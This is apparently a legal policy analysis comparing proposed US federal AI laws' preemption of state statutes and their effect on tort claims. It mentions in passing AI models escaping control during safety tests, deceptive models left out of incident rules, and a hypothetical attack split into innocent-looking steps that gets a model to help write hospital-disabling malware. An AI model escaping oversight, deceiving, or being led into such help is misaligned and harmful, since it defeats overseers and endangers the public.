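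The 1990 design has the advantage of letting states sue without waiting for federal regulations, as they might have to under the FRONTIER Act. But its wording also lets a federal settlement block a state's case. Suppose a developer files an incident report ten days late, risking a penalty of up to $10 million, and a sympathetic federal official settles for $50,000. No state could then seek more. Congress could require a judge to approve such settlements after hearing from the states.

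The 2016 law also shows that a state remedy is only as strong as the federal duty it enforces. If the Agriculture Department decides that a food needs no label, a state cannot punish a seller for leaving it off. An AI regulator could similarly define "loss of control" to exclude anything that happens during a test, which would leave incidents like the ones involving Claude out of the reports. Advocacy groups could challenge the definition in court, but that could take years. The bad parts of the GM rule will have been in place for nine years when they lapse in 2028.

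The 1990 act's petition process offers a faster remedy. A state could ask to keep a disclosure rule that fills a specific gap in the federal one, such as a duty to report test incidents. Congress protected many state rules from preemption while early petitions were pending, so the Secretary could not defeat a request by not answering it. An AI bill could do the same, with a deadline for the decision and a right to challenge a refusal in court.

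## Testing each design against existing state laws

Ball's draft and GAAIA would each displace some state laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. One-to-one preemption would displace little beyond the frontier laws, and ARI's blueprint would displace nothing outright. The comparison below divides the three frontier laws by duty and adds five other statutes:

- **AB 2013 (California)** requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, whatever the developer's size.
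- **SB 942 (California)** requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to mark the images, audio and video their systems generate.
- **TRAIGA (Texas)** bans developing or distributing AI systems for certain harmful purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material.
- **SB 189 (Colorado)** replaced the state's law on algorithmic discrimination with lighter duties on businesses.
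- **The Conversational AI Safety Act (Idaho)** places child-safety duties on companies that operate chatbots.

The results depend on two assumptions. The first is that existing AI statutes count as "new" obligations under Ball's draft. If a court took "new" to mean only later laws, every entry in the column for that draft would be "preserved". The second, which applies to the one-to-one column, is that Congress enacts GAAIA's federal duties with a preemption clause that matches them.

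| State duty | Ball's draft | GAAIA | One-to-one | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315) | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced | Preserved, but federal compliance satisfies it |
| Incident reports (SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315) | Uncertain | Uncertain | Displaced | Preserved; unclear if federal compliance satisfies it |
| Whistleblower protection (SB 53, SB 315) | Preserved | Uncertain | Uncertain | Preserved |
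| Ownership filings (RAISE Act, SB 315) | Preserved | Uncertain | Preserved | Preserved |
| Annual audits (SB 315) | Uncertain | Displaced | Displaced | Preserved; unclear if federal compliance satisfies it |
| Training-data summary (AB 2013) | Displaced | Displaced | Preserved | Preserved |
| Marks on AI content (SB 942) | Uncertain | Uncertain | Preserved | Preserved |
| Bans on developing harmful systems (TRAIGA) | Displaced in part | Displaced | Preserved | Preserved |
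| Duties on developers (Colorado's SB 189) | Displaced | Displaced | Preserved | Preserved |
| Chatbot safety for children (Idaho) | Uncertain | Uncertain | Preserved | Preserved |

Only some of these results come from the people who wrote the designs. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said GAAIA would take over or preempt AB 2013, part of SB 942 and the three frontier laws. Bullock described one-to-one preemption as giving up state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. ARI wrote that state laws without a federal equivalent would "remain untouched".

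The GAAIA entries for Texas, Colorado and Idaho follow Bullock, who thought the draft would almost certainly displace the Texas and Colorado laws but was unsure about Idaho's. Ball's draft names no state statute, so the entries in its column are based only on the draft's wording.

All four designs are much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Haykel's *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025) graded state laws by how likely the moratorium was to void them, and gave the worst grade to an Illinois law that bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. None of the four designs would displace that law, because it regulates employers that use AI, not AI developers.

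### The frontier laws under Ball's "disclosure mandates"

Ball defines disclosure mandates as including requirements to disclose an AI system's use, capabilities, limitations or "safety or impact assessments". A state requirement to publish a safety framework easily fits that definition. A state could argue that the draft displaces only duties that "regulate model development, training, evaluation, or release", and that a duty to publish a document regulates none of these. A court would probably reject that reading, because under it the draft would displace almost no disclosure duties.

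Incident reports are harder to classify. The definition begins with "including", so its list of examples is open-ended, and a developer could argue that a compulsory report to the state is a disclosure mandate. California could reply that the examples all concern what a system is like, while an incident report describes an event. The state could also point to Ball's rules for federal frameworks, which require developers to make reporting commitments "consistent with applicable law". That phrase suggests that other reporting laws would still exist.

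Whether California could still require a report might depend on the incident. It could probably require one for the theft of a model's weights, because the theft has nothing to do with how the developer trained or tested the model. If a model escaped control during a safety test, however, the developer could argue that a reporting duty regulates "evaluation", and California might not receive a report. One sentence excluding incident reports to government agencies from the definition would prevent this.

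SB 53's whistleblower protection is more likely to survive preemption because it stops a company from punishing certain employees who report a danger, but doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. New York and Illinois do require disclosure in their ownership filings, but of information about the company rather than an AI system.

Illinois's audit requirement could partly survive Ball's draft. The draft does not list audits among its subjects, and it would have developers explain when they will use outside evaluators, including ones "recognized by State or Federal law", which suggests that state verification programs would continue. A duty to publish an auditor's findings would be more vulnerable to preemption because the findings are a safety assessment. Illinois could end up requiring audits whose results stay with the developer.

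### What "federalized" means

When it released GAAIA, Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and would "preempt" AB 2013 and part of SB 942. Roll Call reported that the bill itself makes no such distinction. Section 121 of the House draft has "Federalization" in its title, but its only operative rule bans state laws that specifically regulate model development. The office's own section-by-section summary uses both terms for the section, with "Federalization" in the heading and "Preempts" in the first line beneath it.

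A state would therefore lose both "federalized" and "preempted" laws, but Congress would replace only the federalized ones. It would impose its own version of the frontier duties, which state attorneys general could opt in to enforce, but it would not enact a federal version of AB 2013.

The U.S. House text would limit state enforcement. A state could not sue a developer while the US Attorney General had a case pending over the same violation. If the state sued first, a later federal case would put the state's case on hold. Trahan's office compared the arrangement to the Clean Air Act and to COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy. COPPA is the closer match because it lets states enforce federal rules, while the Clean Air Act also gives states a large part in writing rules, which GAAIA would not.

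"Federalized" also overstates how much of the state laws Congress would adopt. The Future of Privacy Forum found several provisions missing from the federal version, including the ownership filings and the requirement to tell employees about their whistleblower rights.

Trahan's office named AB 2013 among the laws the draft would preempt, although the draft contains no federal counterpart to it. At least one sponsor's office therefore meant the preemption clause to go beyond one-to-one preemption. Bullock mentions commentators who thought GAAIA would displace only the three frontier laws and similar later ones. Bullock doubted that a court would agree, and suggested that the sponsors clarify the text if this was what they meant. Trahan's office had already named AB 2013 by then, so an amendment limiting the clause to the frontier laws would have changed the policy.

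GAAIA may also displace less of the state frontier laws than the office expected, because it spares state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model. If someone steals the weights of a chatbot already on sale, a California rule requiring a report of the theft concerns an event after deployment. Section 121 defines deployment as making a model "available for use" without saying that the users must be outside the company, so California could argue that even an incident during internal use comes after deployment. States could defend whistleblower rules in a similar way, since those rules govern how a company treats its staff. A court might apply the exception as written, even though the sponsors plainly wanted a single federal system.

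### Chatbot duties that reach into training

Whether GAAIA displaces Idaho's law depends on whether a duty that a company can meet only through training "specifically regulates" development. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a briefing against the draft, argues that the only way to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm is to train the model differently, so such rules regulate development "by definition". The Future of Privacy Forum thought a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than one that requires changes to training. Bullock was unsure about laws that companies could realistically satisfy only through training.

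Americans for Responsible Innovation overstates the point, because a company can also block harmful answers with an outside filter. But how well filters work is a factual question whose answer may vary by company and over time. A child-safety law could survive one lawsuit because filters worked well enough and fail in another because teenagers had learned to get around them, which would be a strange reason for a state to lose the law.

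Ball's draft could treat two companies that offer homework chatbots in Idaho differently. Suppose one is a startup that rents its model from a large laboratory, and the other is the laboratory itself. The draft lets states regulate companies that deploy AI, so Idaho could enforce its law against the startup. The laboratory could argue that applying the law to its own chatbot would regulate how it trains its model on a mental health subject, which the draft forbids states to do. If that argument succeeded, Idaho could penalize the startup, which cannot retrain the model, but not the laboratory, which can. The startup might gain protection by fine-tuning the model slightly, because the draft counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version.

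Congress could avoid this by preserving any state rule on how chatbots interact with the public, even if some companies can comply only by retraining their models. That would give states real influence over training. GAAIA's sponsors would probably object, but neither their draft nor Ball's sets a federal standard for how chatbots must interact with children.

### Texas's bans on harmful systems

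Trahan's office lists laws on child sexual abuse material among the general laws GAAIA would preserve. Bullock says GAAIA would displace the ban in Texas's TRAIGA on developing AI to produce such material. Both can be right, because a general criminal law against producing the material would survive, but TRAIGA's ban applies specifically to building AI systems.

Texas could still prosecute anyone who distributed such a system, since distribution comes at or after deployment, but it could no longer act while someone was still building one. Ball's draft would let Texas keep this ban because sexual abuse material isn't one of the draft's four subjects. However, TRAIGA also bans developing systems intended to discriminate unlawfully or encourage self-harm, and discrimination and mental health are two of the four.

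Congress has little reason to displace any of these bans. They depend on the developer's intent, so an ordinary company complies as long as it doesn't set out to cause serious harm. Even if all fifty states passed slightly different versions, they would add almost no burden. Congress could exempt state laws that forbid developing AI for an unlawful purpose.

### Training data and marks on AI content

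Trahan's office defended displacing AB 2013 by arguing that the law has no size threshold and so burdens startups and open-source developers. GAAIA would instead "concentrate transparency reporting at the frontier level." This argument would justify exempting small developers, but it doesn't explain why the largest ones should stop publishing training-data summaries, which GAAIA would not require from anyone.

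The nearest substitute in the U.S. House of Representatives draft is a NIST pilot program for a model documentation template. Developers would not have to use the template, and its suggested items include the training data's cutoff date but not its contents. Ball's draft would have developers that spend over $1 billion describe their controls on where datasets come from. A musician would learn little from either about whether a company had trained on recorded songs.

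Trahan's office predicted that SB 942 would be partly preempted but did not specify which part. The law requires companies to mark their AI-generated content and to offer a free tool for detecting it. The tool requirement seems likely to survive because it concerns what companies offer the public. The marking requirement could survive too. If a company's software adds the mark after the model has produced an image, the requirement would not affect training. Ball's definition of disclosure mandates expressly covers labels on AI-generated content, but the draft preempts a labeling rule only to the extent that the rule regulates how developers build or release models.

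GAAIA's substitute is again voluntary. The office says NIST would write standards for marking content, but the bill assigns them to CAISI. The section that creates CAISI expires after three years, so the body responsible for the guidelines could cease to exist at about the time the preemption ends.

### Doubts about matching and equivalence

One-to-one preemption gives the clearest results for laws outside frontier safety, because GAAIA has no binding federal rule on chatbots, training data or content marks. Within frontier safety, the result depends on how narrowly Congress defines a subject. If the subject is "whistleblowers at AI companies", a weak federal protection would displace a strong state one. If it is "reports that a company broke the law", California could still protect employees who report legal but dangerous work. Drafters who want one-to-one preemption should match federal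 and state laws by individual duty rather than by broad topic.

The FRONTIER Act comes close to a one-to-one exchange. It preempts state law only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so AB 2013, SB 942 and the Texas, Colorado and Idaho laws would largely survive. State whistleblower protections should also survive because they fall outside those three subjects.

ARI's blueprint would reduce duplicate work but not eliminate it. A developer that met the federal standard for safety frameworks would also satisfy California's framework requirement. It would still have to file ownership information in New York and Illinois, and it might have to meet their 72-hour incident deadline and hire the auditor Illinois requires. The blueprint would protect whistleblowers who disclose violations, so state rules protecting other disclosures would still apply. A large laboratory could manage these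 duties, but supporters of preemption want a single rulebook.

### What would replace the state duties

This table shows the federal counterpart, if any, to each state duty under the two designs that displace the most:

| State duty | Ball's draft | GAAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | More detailed contents, but no express duty to comply | Similar duty, with federal power to set minimum quality |
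| Incident reports | Each developer sets its own terms | Broader triggers, but slower than New York and Illinois |
| Whistleblower protection | None, but state law survives | Covers only reports of federal violations |
| Ownership filings | None, but state law survives | None |
| Annual audits | None | Licensed verifiers every six months |
| Training-data summary | None | Voluntary template |
| Marks on AI content | None | Voluntary guidelines |
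| Bans on developing harmful systems | None | None |
| Duties on developers in Colorado | None | None |
| Chatbot safety for children | Published annex on minors | None |

GAAIA, the U.S. House of Representatives draft, would replace the states' framework and audit requirements with stronger ones. It would let the Commerce Department regulate the "thresholds" and "methodologies" for managing catastrophic risk, as well as the quality of published documents. That might allow officials to reject a limit as lenient as the one xAI once set for dishonesty, which no state can clearly do. The draft would also replace Illinois's annual audit with two checks a year by a licensed firm, which would also judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

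Federal penalties might also be stronger. If a developer went 30 days without publishing a framework, GAAIA would allow fines of up to $30 million, because it counts each day separately. California's limit is $1 million per violation, so the same lapse would bring a fine of at most $1 million unless a court also counted each day. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that federal penalties could be weaker, since the state laws do not clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day, but for a single long violation the federal penalties seem more likely to be stronger.

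GAAIA's incident reporting rules would go beyond the state laws by making developers report any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which could include a user getting past a safety filter. But they leave out deceptive models and give developers longer to report than New York and Illinois do.

The exchange is poor for state laws outside frontier safety. Bullock thought it made no political sense to displace child-safety laws, which have powerful supporters, in return for a bill with strong frontier provisions and nothing on children. The same objection applies to Colorado's law, because residents would lose whatever it requires of developers and get no federal rule on automated decisions, although general civil rights law would still apply.

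Whistleblower protection is the one frontier duty that GAAIA might replace with something weaker. Suppose a safety engineer in California concludes that a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, but that the company is breaking no law. SB 53 protects the engineer for reporting a substantial danger to the state's attorney general. GAAIA protects only people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law. It improves on SB 53 by covering contractors and all employees and by awarding double back pay, but those provisions would not help this engineer if a court held that the federal act had displaced California's rule. Bullock prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers substantial and specific dangers even when nobody has broken the law. Congress could adopt that standard or expressly preserve the state protections.

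## Preserving tort and common-law claims

A developer that breaks a federal disclosure law pays any fine to the government, not to people injured by its model. To recover medical costs or the value of lost property, an injured person normally has to bring a tort claim, most often for negligence. Most tort law is common law, which judges develop case by case, and each state has its own version.

Ball's 2025 draft, ARI's blueprint and Beier and MacCarthy's licensing plan all leave compensation to state tort and common-law claims. In Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that the common law applies to AI in a way it has not traditionally applied to internet services, which Section 230, a federal statute, protects from many lawsuits over what their users post. But Ball's draft leaves Section 230 unchanged. If courts decided that Section 230 also covers chatbot answers, victims would lose the remedy the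 draft relies on. A bill that relies on tort law should therefore specify that Section 230 does not cover what a developer's own model generates.

Congress can also end these lawsuits without mentioning them. If it bars state "requirements" on some subject, courts must decide whether a negligence verdict counts as one.

### When a lawsuit counts as a state requirement

In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court decided that common-law duties can be "requirements" under the federal law that bars states from imposing a "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. It reasoned that an award of damages puts pressure on a company much as a statute does. Rose Cipollone, a smoker, had sued the cigarette makers in 1983, and her family continued the case after she died of lung cancer. Under the ruling, the family could not argue that advertisements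 published after the law took effect should have carried stronger warnings, but it could still sue over the companies' testing and research, which were unrelated to advertising.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) applied the same reading to medical devices. A balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a detailed review, and federal law barred state requirements that differed from or added to federal ones. The Court held that Riegel's negligence claim would impose such a requirement, reasoning that a reference to a state's requirements includes common-law duties unless the statute indicates otherwise. The claim was barred even though negligence law applies to all products, not just medical devices.

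*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) had the opposite result because Congress used different words. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat, and its propeller killed her. Her husband argued that the motor should have had a propeller guard. The federal boating act said that states may not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce a law or regulation" setting their own safety standards for boats. The Court unanimously read "a law or regulation" to mean statutes and regulations, not common law. It reasoned that if "law" had its broadest meaning, Congress would not have needed to add "regulation". The act also expressly preserved common-law liability.

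A preemption clause that covers common-law requirements may still leave many claims intact. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas peanut farmers blamed a weedkiller for damaging their crops. Federal pesticide law barred state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Supreme Court let the farmers sue over the product's design and testing, since neither is labeling. It also held that a claim about the label itself could survive if the state duty was equivalent to the federal one. The Court took up the same clause in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, which concerns the weedkiller Roundup, so drafters should check that case before relying on *Bates* for claims about warnings.

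In *Cipollone* and *Bates*, federal law controlled what a company told the public, but the Court still allowed claims about how the company had tested its product. A clause that preempts only state disclosure rules should likewise allow people to sue AI developers over careless testing.

### Why a savings clause may not be enough

Congress often adds a savings clause to protect lawsuits, but courts can still find that a particular suit conflicts with federal law. Under the car safety act, complying with a federal standard "does not exempt" anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier*, the airbag case, the Supreme Court held that this provision kept the act's express preemption clause from blocking the suit, but that the suit could still be preempted if it conflicted with federal law. The Court found a conflict because regulators had wanted a mix of airbags and other restraints, introduced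 gradually, and a verdict requiring airbags in every car would have interfered with that plan.

Eleven years later, the Court allowed a similar suit in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a crash while wearing only a lap belt in the back of a minivan. The federal standard let carmakers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. Regulators had allowed the choice mainly because they doubted that the shoulder belt was worth its cost there, not because they wanted a mix of belts. A verdict for Williamson's family therefore would not have defeated any important federal purpose.

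*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) involved no express preemption clause. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The manufacturer argued that the FDA's approval of the drug's warning label barred her suit. The Court let Levine keep her jury award because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's permission, and because nothing showed that Congress meant FDA approval to prevent such suits. It added that lawsuits can reveal dangers that an agency with limited resources misses.

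For an AI law, the outcome under these cases would depend on why Congress left a choice to developers. If Congress lets each developer choose its own tests because it wants them to try different methods, a developer could argue that its case resembles Honda's. If Congress leaves the choice open because it has not decided which tests are best, the case looks more like *Williamson*. Drafters should be careful with statements of purpose because a defendant may later quote them.

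### The savings language in each text

Of the four texts below, only GAAIA names the common law in its savings language:

| Text | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | General laws, "provided such laws do not impose obligations on developers" concerning training or release | The proviso describes most negligence suits against developers |
| GAAIA | General laws, common-law remedies and rules on deployment | It preserves "remedies" but does not mention duties |
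| FRONTIER Act, July | General laws that "do not target" AI developers | It displaces any "other requirement" and does not mention common law |
| ARI | Liability under "otherwise applicable state law", even for a developer that complies | The equivalence rule might apply to common-law duties |

#### Ball's proviso

On one reading, the proviso in Ball's draft would remove most of the claims praised in the draft's findings. Negligence is a law of general applicability, so the draft seems to protect a suit against a developer for training a model carelessly. But a verdict against the developer would mean that it should have trained the model differently. That is an obligation concerning training, so the proviso would take the protection away. Most negligence suits against developers, as opposed to companies that only deploy their models, will allege that the developer should have built, tested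 or released the model differently.

The claim would probably survive even without the savings clause, because the developer would still have to show that the draft's ban covers it. That ban applies to a "law or regulation", which is close to the phrase that the Supreme Court read to exclude common law in *Sprietsma*. It also covers only "new" obligations, and courts have applied negligence law to new products for more than a century. Finally, the obligation must concern pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health, and a claim that careless training let a criminal attack a power grid concerns none of these. The developer would have a better argument against a claim that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm, because that claim concerns mental health.

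Other parts of the draft favor the injured person. A second savings provision, which lacks the proviso, protects general laws that do not target AI developers. The draft also specifies what courts are to consider in common-law suits over AI, which would be odd if it had abolished many of them. Still, Congress should not make victims litigate whether their claims survive. It could apply the proviso only to state laws on deployment, as the FRONTIER Act does, and add the common law to the draft's list of what it preserves.

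#### The two House texts

GAAIA is safer for common-law claims because its ban covers any "law or regulation" and otherwise repeats the opening words of the boating act almost exactly, which makes *Sprietsma* a close precedent. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also lists common-law remedies among the things the draft expressly does not preempt.

According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would not "abridge or alter" those remedies. Congress used almost the same phrase in the savings clause of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. In *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Abilene Cotton Oil* (1907), the Supreme Court nevertheless barred a shipper from suing over an unreasonable freight rate, because Congress had given a federal commission the power to judge rates. The Court refused to let the savings clause defeat the rest of the act.

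An AI developer could similarly argue that a jury would interfere with federal testing frameworks by demanding different tests. DLA Piper noted that GAAIA explains its preemption as a way for the federal government to establish "testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks". The developer's argument is weaker than the railroad's because GAAIA would not have a federal agency approve each model, but the statement of purpose makes it easier to raise.

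The FRONTIER Act's sponsors took much of their preemption clause from Ball but broadened it in a way that matters for lawsuits. Ball's draft displaces a "law or regulation", while the House text displaces any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement". Citing *Riegel*, a developer would argue that "requirement" includes common-law duties. A court could instead read the word to mean only official rules like the others on the list, but the sponsors should not rely on courts to do so.

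The bill's exception for generally applicable laws should save most negligence claims. *Riegel* is less of a threat to them because the medical device statute in that case had no such exception. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from most suits over catastrophes but gives developers no similar protection, which suggests that the sponsors did not intend to block these suits against developers. A developer could still argue that a verdict about how it assesses a frontier model "targets" an AI developer. The sponsors could resolve this question in the full text of the November revisions.

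#### ARI's rule on compliance

ARI would have the law state that compliance creates "no immunity, safe harbor, or presumption against liability". The same rule would apply to examinations, so a developer could not defeat a lawsuit just by showing that it had passed a federal examination. This goes further than the clause in *Geier*, which did not mention presumptions, but like that clause, it does not rule out conflict preemption. A conflict is unlikely, though, because the blueprint describes the federal standards as a floor and lets states demand more.

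ARI should fix an overlap between its compliance-equivalence rule and its rule against immunity. Compliance equivalence lets a developer satisfy a matching state "requirement" by meeting the federal one. If "requirement" includes common-law duties, as it did in *Riegel*, a developer that passed the federal tests could claim that it had also satisfied its duty of care. The rule against immunity would probably prevail because it deals specifically with liability, but limiting equivalence to state statutes and regulations would remove the doubt.

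### Ball's instructions to courts

Ball's draft would have courts consider two facts in any common-law suit over AI. The first is the "distribution mode", meaning whether the developer runs the model on its own servers, installs it on customers' devices, releases the weights for download, or releases the weights together with the code and training data. The second is whether anyone had "material control", which requires both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in the situation that caused the harm.

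A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers would usually have material control, because it can watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has none when someone downloads the model and misuses it on their own computer. This distinction is fair in a suit over what happened after release, because a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

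Material control fits claims of careless testing less well, since the mistake came before release. An open-weight developer would point out that it had no control when the harm occurred. The victim could reply that a company that can't recall its model should test it more carefully before release. The draft does not specify which way either fact should count, creates no presumption, and leaves the burden of proof unchanged. Two juries could therefore use the same fact to reach opposite conclusions. Congress could avoid this by making material control relevant only to what a developer did or failed to do after release.

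The requirement of legal authority could also help a developer avoid responsibility by contract. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, says in a summary of its model liability bill that developers use contracts to push liability onto startups that can do little to test or fix the model. Under Ball's definition, a developer might give a startup sole legal authority over a chatbot, keep the technical ability to shut it down, and then deny that it has material control. Courts should disregard such a contract when the developer can still change or stop the system.

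### A suit over careless testing

Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework, follows it, and reports truthfully on its new model. Its tests check whether the model refuses direct requests for help with cyberattacks. An employee proposes also testing whether the model helps when an attack is split into small, innocent-looking steps. The test would cost $200,000, and the company declines because it wants to release the model on time.

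A criminal later uses that method to write software that disables a hospital's equipment. One patient suffers a brain injury and $8 million in losses. The patient sues the developer on three separate allegations: it should have run the extra test, it should have warned customers that it had not, and it should have hired outside testers.

To decide what care was reasonable, courts sometimes compare a precaution's cost with the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a $200,000 test had a 5 percent chance of preventing an $8 million injury, its expected benefit would be $400,000, twice its cost, even before counting other possible victims. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy standard does not require verifiers to make this comparison, so lawsuits can fill a gap in the federal standard as well as compensate victims.

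The table shows whether federal law would let each allegation proceed. The patient would still have to prove negligence.

| Allegation | Ball | GAAIA | FRONTIER Act, July | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should have run the test | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives | Almost certainly survives |
| Should have warned customers | Uncertain | Probably survives | Uncertain | Almost certainly survives |
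| Should have hired outside testers | Probably survives | Probably survives | Uncertain | Almost certainly survives |

The first allegation has a good chance of surviving preemption under every proposal. A cyberattack on a hospital is outside Ball's four subjects, and a developer's own testing is outside the FRONTIER Act's three. *Cipollone* and *Bates* also support separating a duty to test from a duty to disclose.

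The warning claim is more vulnerable to preemption. Ball's draft bars states from making developers disclose an AI system's "limitations," at least where the duty regulates development or release. The FRONTIER Act covers disclosure of a model's capabilities to any person if it relates to catastrophic risk. The patient could argue that the missing warning concerned an ordinary danger to one hospital. The developer could reply that the same weakness might let someone shut down a power grid. Under the bill, the more dangerous the weakness, the stronger the developer's argument for preemption, which the sponsors can't have intended.

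The third allegation raises the same problem under the FRONTIER Act, because outside evaluation is one of the subjects the Act preempts. The general-law exception should protect both claims, but the developer could delay the case for years by litigating whether it does.

If the developer had instead promised the extra test in its framework and then skipped it, the patient could argue that state law imposed no duty beyond the federal one, since the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. That claim should survive, by analogy with *Bates*, even if a court read the preemption clause broadly. Ball's draft would make the argument harder because it does not expressly require developers to follow their frameworks.

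#### Proving the claim

The Future of Life Institute argues that requiring victims to prove negligence is an "impossible burden" when developers make their design and testing choices privately. Disclosure rules would ease that burden. The patient could use the published framework to show which tests the developer had planned, and could ask the court for audit reports. The House text would require large developers to keep a full copy of each compliance audit for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward. Ball's draft would let courts release the trade secrets and other confidential business information that developers must submit to a federal agency, but only under an order that keeps the material private.

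None of these documents has to mention the employee's rejected proposal. The patient would need to find it in the company's internal messages. A court can order the company to hand those over, but an injured person may not know to ask for them. The burden is therefore heavy, though calling it "impossible" overstates it.

The developer would tell the jury that it had complied with federal law. In ordinary negligence cases, compliance with a safety statute is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive. Complying with a disclosure law would be weak evidence, because a company could comply by publishing an inadequate testing plan. Passing ARI's federal examination would be much stronger evidence, since government staff would have judged whether the safeguards were adequate.

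### Writing a clause that preserves lawsuits

A clause that reliably protects these suits needs several elements:

1. It should limit preemption to state statutes, regulations and agency orders, and avoid the word "requirement" or define it to exclude common-law duties.
2. It should preserve duties and claims as well as remedies. It should also name state statutes on wrongful death and product liability, because a reference to "common law" alone may miss them.
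3. It should make compliance with the federal law admissible as evidence but not a defense or a presumption.
4. It should describe the federal duties as minimums and rule out implied preemption, except where a developer could not obey both federal and state law.
5. It should protect claims about training, testing and release expressly, with no proviso that takes the protection away.

The fourth element has a precedent in the nutrition labeling law of 1990, in which Congress specified that the law preempts only those state laws it expressly preempts. A similar provision would make an argument like Honda's much harder to make.

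One possible wording is: "Nothing in this Act preempts a duty, claim or remedy under State common law, or under a State statute of general application on injury, death or product liability, including a claim about the training, testing or release of an AI model. Compliance with this Act is evidence of reasonable care but is not a defense and creates no presumption. The duties in this Act are minimums. This Act preempts no State law by implication unless a developer cannot comply with both."

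Congress could also give victims a federal claim so that they depend less on state law. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people bring product liability claims under federal law when an AI system causes harm. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which endorsed the bill, argued that strong liability encourages companies to consider safety while designing a product. A House Democrat has released a draft bill that would also make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Future of Life Institute would go further and hold developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

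### The case for limiting lawsuits

The strongest objection to preserving every suit is that juries can create a patchwork too. One jury might decide that a developer should have run the split-task test, while another might find the developer's testing reasonable without it. Companies would have to prepare for the strictest verdict, much as they would for the strictest statute. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court worried that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. A jury hearing from one person injured by an AI model could likewise overlook the millions of people the model helped.

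Some House legislators want to limit lawsuits against carmakers for a similar reason. A proposal from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would change the savings clause at issue in *Geier* so that meeting a federal standard "exempts" a company from common-law liability for failing to exceed it. Its stated aims are to apply safety standards uniformly and to stop lawsuits from replacing them.

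If Congress copied that wording into an AI disclosure law, the hospital patient would probably lose, because the developer met every federal duty and the patient is arguing that it should have done more. But cars are a poor comparison. A federal car standard usually sets a level of performance, such as how well a belt must hold, while a disclosure rule lets the company choose the level. The exemption would therefore let developers set the limits of their own liability.

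Illinois legislators have considered a narrower version, SB 3444, which would limit a developer's liability for harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, if the developer published safety and transparency reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The injured patient could still sue, because the harm was too small for the limit to apply. If the attack had killed 100 patients, their families might recover nothing from a developer that had only been careless. A cap on total damages would protect a company from ruin without denying compensation to the victims of the worst disasters.

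Lawsuits may also discourage candid incident reports. Congress has dealt with this problem in transportation. The National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident are not admissible in damages suits, but the facts its investigators collect can be. An AI law could similarly keep incident reports out of evidence while letting victims obtain the underlying logs and test results.

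A compliance defense makes more sense when the government has examined the specific safeguard in dispute. The FDA spent many hours reviewing devices like the one in *Riegel* before approving them. Congress could offer developers a similar defense if a federal examiner had all the relevant information, reviewed the disputed test and found it adequate. The developer in the hospital case would not qualify unless it had told the examiner about the $200,000 test it declined to run. Neither Ball's draft nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act provides for such a review, so neither offers a good basis for the defense.
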